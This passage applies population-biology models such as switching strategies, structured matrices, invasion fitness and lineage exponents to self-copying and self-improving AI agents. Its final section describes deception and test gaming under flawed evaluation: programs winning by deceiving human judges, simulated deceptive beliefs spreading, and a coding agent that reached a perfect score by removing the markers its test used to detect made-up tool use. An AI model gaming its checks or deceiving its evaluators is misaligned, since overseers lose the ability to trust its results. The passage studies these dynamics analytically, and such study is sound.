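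Suppose hardware prices alternate between high and low, and each level lasts τ days on average. A different strategy suits each price. Agents with the right strategy grow at rate *f*, and those with the wrong one grow at rate *f* − Δ. Every agent switches strategies at random at rate *H*.

Random switching has two costs. While prices are steady, the right strategy loses a fraction *H* of its users each day to the wrong one, which lowers growth by *H*. When prices change, most agents have the wrong strategy. The ones that can grow at full speed are the few that switched early and those that switch soon after the change, which together amount to about 2*H*/Δ of the population. Regrowing from this small group costs ln(Δ/2*H*) once per price change, so the long-run growth rate is roughly

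*f* − *H* − (1/τ) ln(Δ/2*H*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *H* to zero gives the best switching rate, *H* = 1/τ, which is about one switch per price period on average. If several conditions could come next, the best rate of switching to each is the probability that it comes next, divided by τ.

A sensor imposes a daily penalty of *c* but nearly removes the wait after each change. The table is based on the assumptions that Δ is 0.2 per day and that an agent with a sensor responds within a day on average.

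| Average time between changes | Best random switching rate | Highest daily cost at which sensing wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 2% a day | 4.9 percentage points |
| 100 days | 1% a day | 3.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 days | 0.1% a day | 0.5 percentage points |

A sensor that lowers growth by one percentage point a day is worth having if prices change every 100 days but not if they change every 1,000. It slows growth every day but helps only when conditions change. Sensing is also worth more when agents can't tell which condition will come next, since agents that switch at random must then spread across several strategies.

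These results assume that conditions last long enough for the mixture of strategies to settle and that every strategy keeps some users. The second assumption may fail in a small population. With 1,000 days between changes, the best switching rate keeps only about 0.5 per cent of agents in reserve, which is half an agent in a population of 100. Random switching also fails if identical copies of a digital agent start from the same random seed, because they will all switch at the same moment.

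Environmental signals are sometimes wrong. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* describes a compromise in which organisms respond to a signal only with some probability, and reports a model in which this can outperform random switching. In *A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments*, Cheong, Tan and colleagues (2016) found conditions under which selection favours less accurate sensors.

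### Selection on the strategy and selection on the rule

Selection on agents' current strategies can favour different outcomes from selection on their rules for switching strategies. *Adaptive noise* makes this point about bacteria that switch between states. Selection acts on the genotype that produces all the states, so it can favour a genotype that always keeps some cells in a state that doesn't suit current conditions.

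In the price example with 100 days between changes, a lineage that never switches but happens to start with the right strategy grows one percentage point a day faster than a lineage that switches at the best rate. It gains on the switching lineage by a factor of 2.7 before prices change. In the next 100 days, the lineage that never switches ends up about 500 million times smaller than it would have been with the right strategy throughout, while the switching lineage ends up only about 27 times smaller. A trial that ended before prices changed would wrongly select the rule of never switching.

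Copying successful agents is also a rule that an agent can inherit. In the example where a popular strategy killed its users, the strategy gained share among agents that copied one another. A lineage that ignored its neighbours would have kept its numbers while the others shrank, so a starting share of 1 per cent would have risen to about 3 per cent by day 153. Selection on rules was therefore working against copying while copying was spreading the strategy.

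The difference also depends on what a new copy receives. If it starts with a default strategy, the lineage loses the parent's switches but keeps the switching rule. If it starts with its parent's current strategy, the lineage keeps both. The same applies to learned improvements, which the section on designed successors covers. A model can treat switching as another move between states, like going into storage, as long as it tracks the switching rule as well as the strategy.

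### Hundreds of LLM agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated a population of 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Nobody enters or leaves, so the population changes only when users switch by copying the set-ups of more successful peers.

A set-up consists of a model and an attitude, either Collective or Selfish. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small and run with low reasoning effort to save money. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude, first in plain English and then as a program. The programs responded to what other players did, but the models didn't rewrite them during play.

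The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each, in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the total contributed is doubled and split equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but it disappears for good if everyone harvests heavily in the first round.

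After every four games, each user looked at one random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))).

Here π′ and π are the peer's and the user's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time. The largest possible payoff difference raises this only to 73 per cent if the peer did better, or lowers it to 27 per cent if the peer did worse. The model and the attitude also each had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random, so set-ups with no users could return.

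The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent (the worst possible group total) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4: Collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

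Selfish set-ups dominated all three games in large groups. GPT's Selfish strategies alone reached 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some consist entirely of Collective users, who do well together and attract imitators. If 40 per cent of users are Collective, about one in 40 random groups of four is entirely Collective, while a group of 64 almost never is.

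The rules of the public goods game are probably part of the reason too. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is nearly twice as large in the larger group. Keeping this loss constant would isolate the effect of group size more clearly.

In the large public goods groups, raising the selection strength β from 0.25 to 4 cut the share of Collective users from 23 to 4 per cent and welfare from 19 to 1 per cent. In the common pool game with groups of four, the same change cut Collective users from 61 to 12 per cent but raised welfare from 83 to 94 per cent, because Gemini's Selfish strategies took over and they manage the resource well in small groups. The attitude in a prompt therefore does not reliably predict how much an assistant cooperates.

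Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the mixtures towards which imitation pushes a population, but not how long a real population would take to reach them. The model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which may be large, since the programmers in Kim's study rarely changed provider. A generation in the simulation has no fixed length, so the same change would take about 30 times as long if users reviewed their assistants monthly instead of daily.

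## One model for size, storage, copying and switching

Each model so far follows one or two features of an agent, such as its machines, its age or its strategy, but these features affect one another. Large agents may make more copies than small ones, and agents in storage make none. A structured population model combines these features by tracking how many agents are in each state and how fast they change state, make copies and disappear. In this section, fitness means the growth rate of a type, counting its agents in every state.

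### Replacing age with state

The Leslie matrix is a structured population model in which the state is age. Age predicts little about agents that can copy from birth and don't wear out, so a modeller should use whatever does predict an agent's future as the state, such as its size, its savings or whether it is in storage. *Building integral projection models* (Rees, Childs and colleagues, 2014) states the underlying premise that individuals in the same state have the same odds of each possible future. If knowing an agent's past would improve the forecast, the state is missing relevant information.

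Once the modeller has chosen the states and rates, getting from a model of individuals to a model of the population is "just a matter of bookkeeping", as *Dangerous connections* puts it.

### Small and large agents

Suppose small agents become large at a rate of 1 per day, and large agents make small copies at a rate of 2 per day. Both have a hazard of 0.2. With *S* small agents and *L* large ones,

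d*S*/d*t* = −1.2*S* + 2*L*, and d*L*/d*t* = *S* − 0.2*L*.

The −1.2 includes both the small agents that grow and those that disappear. The four numbers form a table called the transition matrix, in which each column shows what one agent adds to each state per day.

| Change per day in | Per small agent | Per large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small agents | −1.2 | +2 |
| Large agents | +1 | −0.2 |

To find the long-run growth rate, look for a mixture in which both numbers grow at the same rate λ. (Here λ is a rate per day, unlike the daily growth factor in the first section.) The equations then become λ*S* = −1.2*S* + 2*L* and λ*L* = *S* − 0.2*L*. The second gives *S* = (λ + 0.2)*L*, and substituting this into the first gives

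(λ + 1.2)(λ + 0.2) = 2.

The solutions, 0.8 and −2.2, are called eigenvalues. The larger one, 0.8, is the dominant eigenvalue, which is the rate at which the population eventually grows. Substituting it into the equations gives *S* = *L*, so half the agents are small. This mixture is the stable distribution. The other eigenvalue describes how quickly a population with a different mixture approaches it.

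A group of 100 small agents, for example, hardly grows for the first six hours because few of them can copy yet. After one day it has about 82 small agents and 70 large ones, and after two days about 166 small and 165 large. From then on its growth rate is almost exactly 0.8 per day.

### What an agent is worth to the future

After ten days, a population that started with one small agent has 1,987 agents on average, compared with 3,975 for one that started with a large agent. A large agent therefore has twice the reproductive value of a small one. Only the ratio matters, so we can set the values to 1 and 2.

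Weighting agents by these values removes the slow start. A small agent gains one unit of value when it becomes large, which happens at rate 1, and loses its own one unit at rate 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8 a day. A large agent produces two units of value a day in copies and loses its own two units at rate 0.2, for a net gain of 1.6 a day. Both therefore gain 0.8 a day per unit of value, so the total *S* + 2*L* grows at rate 0.8 from the start, whatever the mixture of small and large agents. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* likewise shows that if births and deaths are weighted by reproductive value, every age class has the same average fitness, which equals the population's growth rate.

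Reproductive values also show which risks are worth taking. Borger, Komdeur and colleagues (2023), in *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees*, describe the "asset protection principle", which says that individuals with the most to lose should be the least willing to risk their survival for extra offspring. In our example, a large agent risks two units of reproductive value to make copies worth one unit each. Selection favours a shortcut that raises the agent's hazard from 0.2 to 0.3 only if it also raises the copying rate above 2.2.

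An operator with complete logs might try to measure reproductive values by counting descendants. Borger and colleagues tested this method in simulations where they knew the true values. They marked every individual, let its descendants inherit the mark and later counted those descendants. The estimates were biased in the short term and imprecise in the long term, even for simple life histories. Our example shows the short-term bias. If we count each agent as one of its own descendants, a large agent has only 1.4 times as many descendants as a small one after six hours and 1.9 times as many after a day. Borger and colleagues recommend estimating the rates and calculating the values from the matrix instead.

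### Can a new type invade?

Now introduce a rare type whose small agents can also copy, at rate *b*, but grow at only half the speed. Its large agents are the same as before. Its matrix is

| Change per day in | Per small agent | Per large agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small agents | *b* − 0.7 | +2 |
| Large agents | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The new type grows as fast as the established type when its dominant eigenvalue is also 0.8. This requires (0.8 + 0.7 − *b*)(0.8 + 0.2) = 2 × 0.5, so *b* = 0.5. Above that rate, the new type grows faster.

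Reproductive values give the same answer more quickly. Slower growth reduces each small agent's promotions by half a promotion per day, and each promotion adds one unit of reproductive value. Copying adds *b* units, so the new type gains if *b* is above 0.5. This shortcut is exact here because the types differ only in what their small agents do. If they differed in several states, it would be reliable only for small differences.

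The established type can't grow at 0.8 forever, so the comparison also has to allow for crowding. In *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992) propose measuring fitness as the long-run growth rate of a rare type in the conditions set by the established one. Biologists now call this invasion fitness. An established population that neither grows nor shrinks in the long run has a fitness of zero in its own conditions, so a new type can invade if its fitness in those conditions is positive.

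Suppose crowding adds 0.8 to the hazard of every agent, whatever its type or size. The established type's population stops growing, and the new type's growth rate also falls by 0.8. Metz and colleagues show that invasion fitness is then the difference between the two types' uncrowded growth rates.

| Copying rate of small agents, *b* | Uncrowded growth rate | Invasion fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | −0.22 |
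| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 1.08 | +0.28 |

A new type with *b* = 1 would invade and replace the established type, because an agent of the established type would have a fitness of −0.28 if reintroduced. When crowding affects types differently, each may be able to invade the other, and both can persist.

The threshold also changes if full hardware blocks copying. The established type then stops growing when 12 per cent of copy attempts succeed, and the type whose agents attempt more copies over their lifetimes wins. An established agent attempts 8.3 copies on average, and a new one attempts (5 + *b*)/0.7. The new type can therefore invade only if *b* is above 0.83. A type with *b* = 0.6 would invade under random deletion but fail when full hardware blocks copying.

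If conditions fluctuate, no single matrix describes the new type. The modeller applies a different matrix at each step, then divides the total change in the logarithm of the population by the time elapsed to get an average growth rate. Metz and colleagues explain that, without lasting trends, this average settles at a fixed number under very general conditions. Algebra rarely gives this number, but a simulation can estimate it.

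Two types can also have different stable size distributions. When *b* = 1, small agents make up 72 per cent of the new type and half of the established type. If the types are equally numerous, the new one accounts for 59 per cent of small agents but only 36 per cent of large ones, so an operator who inspected only large agents would underestimate its share. Argasinski and Broom show that tracking the mix of ages within each strategy is equivalent to tracking the mix of strategies within each age. The second approach would make this kind of sampling error easier to spot.

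### Adding storage and a second strategy

Storage adds one more state. Suppose operators store large agents at a rate of 0.3 per day, restart stored agents at the same rate, and never lose a stored file.

Now suppose small agents can either grow first, like the established type, or copy early, like the new type with *b* = 1. Agents that grow first switch to copying early at a rate of 0.3 per day, and those that copy early switch back at 0.1 per day. Every new copy starts by growing first, whichever strategy its parent used. The matrix now has four states.

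| Change per day in | Per small agent, growing first | Per small agent, copying early | Per large agent | Per stored agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, growing first | −1.5 | +1.1 | +2 | 0 |
| Small, copying early | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Stored | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The +1.1 is the sum of one copy per day and the 0.1 that switch back. Large and stored agents need no strategy label, because a large agent behaves the same under both strategies and its copies start from the default. If copies inherited their parent's strategy, the label would help predict the future, so the matrix would need six states.

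A computer finds these results:

| State | Share of agents | Reproductive value |
|---|---|---|
| Small, growing first | 40% | 1 |
| Small, copying early | 8% | 1.33 |
| Large | 40% | 1.80 |
| Stored | 12% | 0.54 |

The population grows at 0.70 per day. It would grow at 0.67 with storage but no switching, and at 0.80 without either. A stored agent is worth 30 per cent as much as a large one, because the rest of the population grows while it waits. If the population stopped growing because operators deleted only running agents, a stored agent would be worth as much as a large one.

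All these agents can belong to a single type, since they inherit the rule for switching strategies. A rival type whose small agents start copying early at a rate of 1 instead of 0.3 would grow at 0.76 per day. If crowding affected every state equally, including storage, its invasion fitness would be about 0.06. Selection acts on the rule, even though both types use the same two strategies.

The switching rates here are constant, but agents that imitate one another switch more often to common strategies, which makes the entries of the matrix change with the population. A rare type is still easy to analyse because nearly all the agents it meets belong to the established type, so its own numbers hardly affect its rates.

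The same kind of matrix can combine storage with much finer differences in size. *Are genetic variation and demographic performance linked?* models a perennial plant that can be normal, dormant or flowering, where dormancy plays much the same role as storage does here. The matrix has nine blocks, one for each pair of states, and each block divides plant size into 150 steps.

### When two sizes are too few

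The two-state model assumes that a small agent is equally likely to become large at any moment, however long it has been small. Among new agents that survive, about a tenth become large within two and a half hours, while 5 per cent are still small after three days. If every agent took exactly one day to become large, the population would grow at 0.65 per day instead of 0.80. Dividing the small state into two stages, each lasting half a day on average, gives 0.73, and ten shorter stages give 0.67.

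The number of size classes doesn't always matter this much. Picard and Liang (2014), in *Matrix Models for Size-Structured Populations*, studied 53 tree species in a Central African rain forest. Wide classes made some trees grow unrealistically fast and others unrealistically slowly, but changing the width from 1 to 10 centimetres altered the estimated population growth rates by much less than the sampling error. They also prove that the width has no effect when death and recruitment rates are the same at every size. But in our example only large agents can copy, so how long they take to become large matters.

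An integral projection model avoids size classes by treating size as a continuous quantity. If *n*(*z*, *t*) is the density of agents of size *z* at time *t*, then one step later

*n*(*z*′, *t* + 1) = ∫ *K*(*z*′, *z*) *n*(*z*, *t*) d*z*.

The function *K* replaces the matrix. It adds the chance that an agent of size *z* survives and reaches size *z*′ to the number of copies of size *z*′ that the agent makes. Rees and colleagues build *K* from records of marked individuals by fitting statistical curves that relate size to survival, growth and reproduction. This is worthwhile when size strongly affects an agent's prospects and there are enough records to fit the curves. However, the model needs a maximum size, and a modeller would have to choose one for agents that can keep expanding.

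Physiologically structured models treat both size and time as continuous. According to *Finite dimensional state representation of physiologically structured populations*, their main ingredients are rates of growth, death and birth, which all depend on the individual's state and environment. These models suit a modeller who knows how an agent earns, spends and copies from hour to hour. Integral projection models are better for someone who has only a weekly census.

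De Roos (2008), in *Demographic analysis of continuous-time life-history models*, shows that using shorter time steps doesn't guarantee a more accurate growth rate. He calculated the growth rate of a population of Mediterranean fruit flies, which reproduce continuously, and compared it with the results of age-based matrices, which divide time into steps. Steps of four days, two days and one day gave errors of 2.4, −4.4 and −0.1 per cent, but a half-day step gave an error of 12.4 per cent. He instead calculates the integral in the Euler–Lotka equation by solving a differential equation, which standard software can do.

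A modeller can sometimes ignore size altogether. In *On models of physiologically structured populations*, Diekmann, Gyllenberg and Metz (2019) work out when a simple equation for total biomass gives the same answer as a model that follows every bacterium's size. If each cell grows in proportion to its size, every division succeeds and other risks are the same for all cells, total biomass doesn't depend on when cells divide. If some divisions fail and destroy the cell, the simple equation works only if growth exactly compensates for the losses at each size.

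Growing and copying were equivalent earlier, when growth was proportional to size, but they stop being equivalent if splits can fail. Suppose every agent's stock of machines grows by 10 per cent a day, but one split in five destroys the agent and its machines, and only large agents split, once a day on average. Large agents then lose about twice as many machines as they gain, so forecasting the total number of machines requires knowing how many agents are large.

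### Where the framework breaks down

The most common problem is an unmeasured state. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* explains that models of this kind treat differences between members of a class as negligible for fitness. If half of all large agents ran on unreliable machines and the modeller recorded only the agents' size, the average hazard would seem to fall over time, as in the earlier mixture of agents with high and low hazards. Adding machine type to the state would solve this, but each new feature multiplies the number of states. Five features with ten levels each give 100,000 states.

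An agent's history causes a similar difficulty. If an operator deletes agents after three failed jobs, the modeller can add the number of failures to the state. Picard and Liang note that a matrix can also let the next change depend on the last two states, and Rees and colleagues describe integral projection models with time lags. These methods work when a few numbers can summarise the past, but not when an agent's behaviour depends on everything in a year of notes.

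A positive invasion fitness doesn't guarantee that a small group of a new type will succeed. With *b* = 0.6 and equal crowding, a single small agent of the new type has only about a 4 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, and even with *b* = 1 its chance is only 21 per cent. The established population may also be small. *Invasion and effective size of graph-structured populations* points out that a new type's share can't be less than 1/*N*. In a population of 20, a single newcomer is 5 per cent of the total, so it may change the conditions that the calculation treats as fixed. A later section avoids that assumption by simulating every agent in this example.

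Merging is harder to represent because its rate depends on pairs of agents. If a rare agent merges only with established ones, its partners are plentiful and the rate is roughly constant. *A demographic model for sex ratio evolution* simplifies mating in a similar way, calculating a rare type's growth rate from the established population's mix of states. The modeller must still decide which type the merged agent belongs to. If the merged agent keeps the rare type's features half the time, merging acts partly like an extra hazard. If it blends the features of both, it may belong to neither type. *Fitness* (Metz, 2008) lists clonal reproduction among the conditions for a general definition of invasion fitness, and merging violates that condition.

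Agents that deal mainly with their own relatives also pose a problem, because Metz and colleagues assume that individuals have no lasting or preferential interactions. If copies of a rare type seek one another out to share machines, they meet often no matter how rare they are, and each one's growth depends on how many others it can find.

Finally, the matrix needs a row for every state and the analysis needs a list of types. Metz and colleagues also assume that each favourable mutation spreads through most of the population before the next appears. With an invasion fitness of 0.05 per day, a type that starts as one agent in 10,000 takes about six months to reach half the population. A developer that released a new version every month would introduce several more types in that time, and some might have abilities that require states missing from the matrix.

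## Successors designed by their parents

The matrices above cover only types that the modeller has listed. When agents write their own successors, new types keep arriving, and a forecast needs a rule for what they will be like. Biologists usually assume that new types differ from their parents in small, random ways. An agent that rewrites its own code may change a great deal at once, and it picks changes it expects to help. In this section, fitness means offspring per generation, except where a rate per day is given.

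### What small steps can and can't reach

Adaptive dynamics is a theory that follows a trait through a long series of invasions by new mutants. Baar, Bovier and Champagnat (2015), in *From stochastic, individual-based models to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics*, set out its three main assumptions: the population is large, mutations are rare, and each mutation changes the trait only slightly. A mutant then either dies out or replaces the established type before the next successful mutant appears. If mutations are equally likely to raise or lower the trait *x*, and time is in suitable units, the population follows the canonical equation

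d*x*/d*t* = ½ *m n v s*.

Here *m* is the mutation probability, *n* the size of the established population and *v* the average squared size of a mutation. The slope *s* is how steeply a mutant's invasion fitness rises with its trait. The equation includes a half because only mutations in the favourable direction can invade. Mutation size is squared because a larger favourable step both moves the trait further and gives the mutant a better chance of surviving while rare.

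*Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations* (2023) proves that the equation can hold even when mutations are frequent and happen during an individual's life, provided their effects are small, though not too small. An agent that constantly made minor edits to its own settings might therefore still fit the theory.

The assumption of small steps matters more, because the canonical equation uses only the slope of fitness at the population's present trait. Suppose an agent handles one job at a time, and a version that handled several at once would grow twice as fast, but every partly converted version crashes. The equation would then predict no change. An agent that can program, however, could write the whole conversion in one step. Random changes would rarely manage this. In Hintze's experiment, every copying error in the working part of the genome broke the program.

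A modeller can still use invasion fitness to calculate whether a particular successor would spread, however much it differs from its parent. The theory no longer predicts which successors will appear. Modellers can also less safely assume that a successful invader replaces the established type, since two very different types may coexist.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a real system in which parents write their successors. It starts with one coding agent and archives every agent it discovers (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It picks parents from the archive, favouring those that score well on a coding benchmark and have few children that can edit code. Because writing a successor is a coding task, a child that codes better than its parent may also design better successors.

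### Harris's tree of programs

Harris replaces the small steps with a tree. Each node is a program, and each branch leads to a successor that the program might write. The branches never lead back to an earlier node, because there are so many possible programs that returning to an old one by design is practically impossible. A terabyte could hold any one of more than 10 to the power of two trillion different programs. An exact copy counts as a new node.

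The model needs two sets of numbers. The design probability *Qₙₘ* is the chance that program *m*, when it produces a successor, produces program *n*. It depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. The fitness *fₘ* is the amount of computing power that people give to program *m*'s successors, so people control it. They might base it on the program's performance at some task or on their own opinion of the program. If *yₘ*(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, then

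*yₙ*(*t* + 1) = Σ *Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all possible parents. For example, a program with fitness 3 that writes one design two thirds of the time and another design one third of the time adds two units of the first and one unit of the second.

Suppose one program has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while another program and all its descendants have fitness 2. Starting from one unit each, the first line grows to 3 and stays there. The second grows to 2, then 4, then 8. The second line overtakes the first in generation two and makes up 99.7 per cent of the population by generation ten.

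Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. If one unit of a program has become a lineage of size *Z*(*s*) after *s* generations, the exponent is the limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows. It is 1 for the first line above and 2 for the second. *Z*(*s*) is the product of the lineage's average fitness in each generation, so the exponent is the long-run geometric mean of those averages. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 0.5 has an exponent of about 1.41. A lineage with a constant fitness of 1.5 would outgrow it in the long run, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 0.5 is 2.25.

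No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and its two equally likely successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Each later step changes fitness by half as much as the one before. The best line approaches a fitness of 2, so the first program and its better successor both have an exponent of 2. The worse successor has an exponent of 1, because its descendants' fitness cannot exceed 1. In the long run, only the line that takes the better branch every time keeps a share of the population.

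Coding agents show a similar gap between a program's own success and that of its descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) studied systems that use benchmark scores to choose which agents to modify next, and found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. They propose a measure that combines the scores of the agent's descendants instead. The lineage exponent requires an endless line of descendants, so choosing between real agents requires an estimate of this kind.

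### Why fitness need not rise

The tree's structure does not guarantee that fitness will rise. If each program can write only one successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent, there are no alternatives to select among and fitness falls in every generation. In the Price equation, the selection term never lowers average fitness, but the term for changes between parent and child can.

Random mutation can also keep a population away from the highest fitness. Harris describes a biological model called "survival of the flattest", in which fitness is like the height of a landscape and mutation moves offspring around it. His formula for two traits gives a long-run growth factor of 1.15 per generation for a peak of height 3 that is only as wide as a typical mutation. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide has a factor of 1.81, because fewer offspring fall off it. Biological populations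 in such models settle into a steady mixture of types, which can't happen on the tree because every generation consists of new programs.

Harris proves that fitness rises under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value and almost all programs end up close to it.

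The table applies this to the earlier example, with one successor in ten a locked copy.

| Generation | Fitness 3, then 1 | Same line with locked copies | Constant fitness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 27 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 75.6 | 64 |

The locked copies keep a fitness of 3, so their line falls behind at first but leads from the sixth generation.

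A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each successor has a probability of at least η of being at least as fit as its parent. The successor's offspring may be much less fit. The condition keeps the long-run geometric mean of fitness above η times the highest reachable value. With η at 0.1 and a highest value of 3, that lower bound is only 0.3, which would allow the population to shrink by 70 per cent a generation.

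Digital agents can easily meet part of the locking condition, because a machine can copy their files exactly. Constant fitness is harder, because even a perfect copy of an old agent loses work to newer rivals, as the discussion of obsolescence showed. The theorem also sets no time limit, so a population could meet the condition and still spend a very long time at low fitness.

If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees less. Each time a new program vastly outgrows all the earlier ones, its successors make up most of the next generation, and most of them may be failures. Average fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time, but a large share of the population can have almost no fitness.

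### Selection, learning and search

Harris's theory predicts where a population ends up but not how soon. Lo and Zhao study the speed of this change, using the bet-hedging model described earlier, in which a lineage divides its members between two actions. They suppose that the first action's chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent, so a lineage should now choose it 60 per cent of the time.

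Growth regret measures maladaptation as the growth per generation that a lineage loses by using the wrong proportions. It equals the relative entropy that measured investors' errors, with the lineage's proportions in place of an investor's beliefs. A lineage that still chooses the first action 40 per cent of the time has a regret of 0.081, so it falls behind a well-adapted lineage by about 8 per cent a generation. Halving the gap between the lineage's proportions and the right ones cuts the regret to roughly a quarter of its value.

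In the main example, one agent in 10,000 already has the right behaviour. Under Darwinian adaptation, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the well-adapted one has to grow until it dominates for the population to adapt. Under Lamarckian adaptation, named after a biologist who thought animals pass on acquired traits, the other lineage learns, closing a fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the right one in each generation (this λ is unrelated to the earlier growth factors).

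Agent-directed adaptation adds a search before the learning. The poorly adapted lineage generates *n* variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. If the best variant closes 45 per cent of the gap and learning closes a tenth of the rest (λ = 0.1), 49.5 per cent of the gap remains for the next generation.

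With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the three mechanisms compare as follows.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which regret falls, per generation | Generations until 1% of the regret remains |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, five variants | 1.30 | 4.1 |

Selection is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. At an advantage of 0.081, a lineage takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to a large share of the population. If no agent had the right behaviour at the start, selection alone could never produce it, since the model has no mutation. Learning doesn't depend on the spread of a rare lineage.

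Search always speeds up learning, but learning is faster than selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the initial regret. Here the threshold is 7.8 per cent, though a slightly lower λ may be enough in practice. At a λ of 5 per cent, learning would still remove 99 per cent of the regret in about 45 generations, well before selection could. At 1 per cent, learning would take 223 generations, and selection would remove that much regret sooner.

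Each extra variant helps less than the one before. If ρ is 1, *n* variants add 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) to the rate at which regret falls, and this sum grows without limit as *n* increases. If ρ is 0.5, the amount added has an upper limit, and a single variant provides 44 per cent of it. If generating a variant takes 5 per cent of the resources needed for a round of learning, the plan that uses the fewest resources has nine variants when ρ is 1 and five when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 0.005, not searching uses the fewest resources.

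Some of these assumptions favour the designers. Every variant improves on its parent, and the evaluator never picks the wrong one, whereas a real rewrite can easily make an agent worse. But λ, ρ and *n* stay fixed, so agents in the model never get better at improving themselves. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that adaptation could speed up further if they did.

### When the evaluation is wrong

Suppose the evaluator in this model rewards agents for choosing the first action 50 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent is best. Search and learning then take the lineage to 50 per cent as quickly as they would have taken it to 60, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. Regret as the evaluator measures it falls to zero, but the true regret stops falling at about 0.020, a quarter of its initial value.

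Selection eventually corrects the population in Lo and Zhao's model, because the rare lineage with the right behaviour still has more offspring. But its advantage is only 0.020, so it needs about 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator's target were 58 per cent, the loss would be much smaller, but the correction would take about 11,000 generations.

This correction works only if reproduction depends on real results. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, so their mistakes affect fitness. He considers programs whose fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving the people who judge them. If the two contributions evolve independently, fitness has an upper limit, and locking holds, then the population approaches the maximum of both. For example, if capability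 can contribute up to 2 and deception up to 1, fitness approaches 3, and the most deceptive programs win even though an equally capable honest program would be just as useful.

Independence is a strong assumption. If deceiving people took so much effort that no program could reach both maximums, the winner might deceive less. But the skills that make an agent useful may also make it a better deceiver.

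Harris also asks when high fitness implies high utility, meaning usefulness to people. Under locking and limited fitness, the population's expected utility approaches the average utility of the fittest programs, provided that the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness. That average may still be low if people reward the wrong things. Rare disasters can also invalidate the result. Suppose one program in a million does 10 million units of harm and each of the others does one unit of good. The average utility is then about −9, although almost every program is useful.

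Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations in which a flawed test determines which models reproduce. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a true value to the world and a signal that the test detects. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative. When signal and value were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 per cent to about 35 per cent.

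In another set of simulations, a tenth of the available beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, but deceptive beliefs ended up as 32 per cent of the total. This comparison probably exaggerates the rise, because the final figure also counts beliefs from the other clusters that happened to have a positive signal and a negative value, and some of those would have been there from the start.

Adding random mutation under strong selection raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Eicher then tried gradually improving the evaluator, which cut the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value when used alone. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by about 9 points, raised true value and kept scores steady. Eicher didn't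 test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Because the beliefs are abstract numbers, the percentages are a poor guide to real models.

Harris provisionally suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a computing task, so that programs gain no advantage by deceiving human judges. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use.

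### Generations of different lengths

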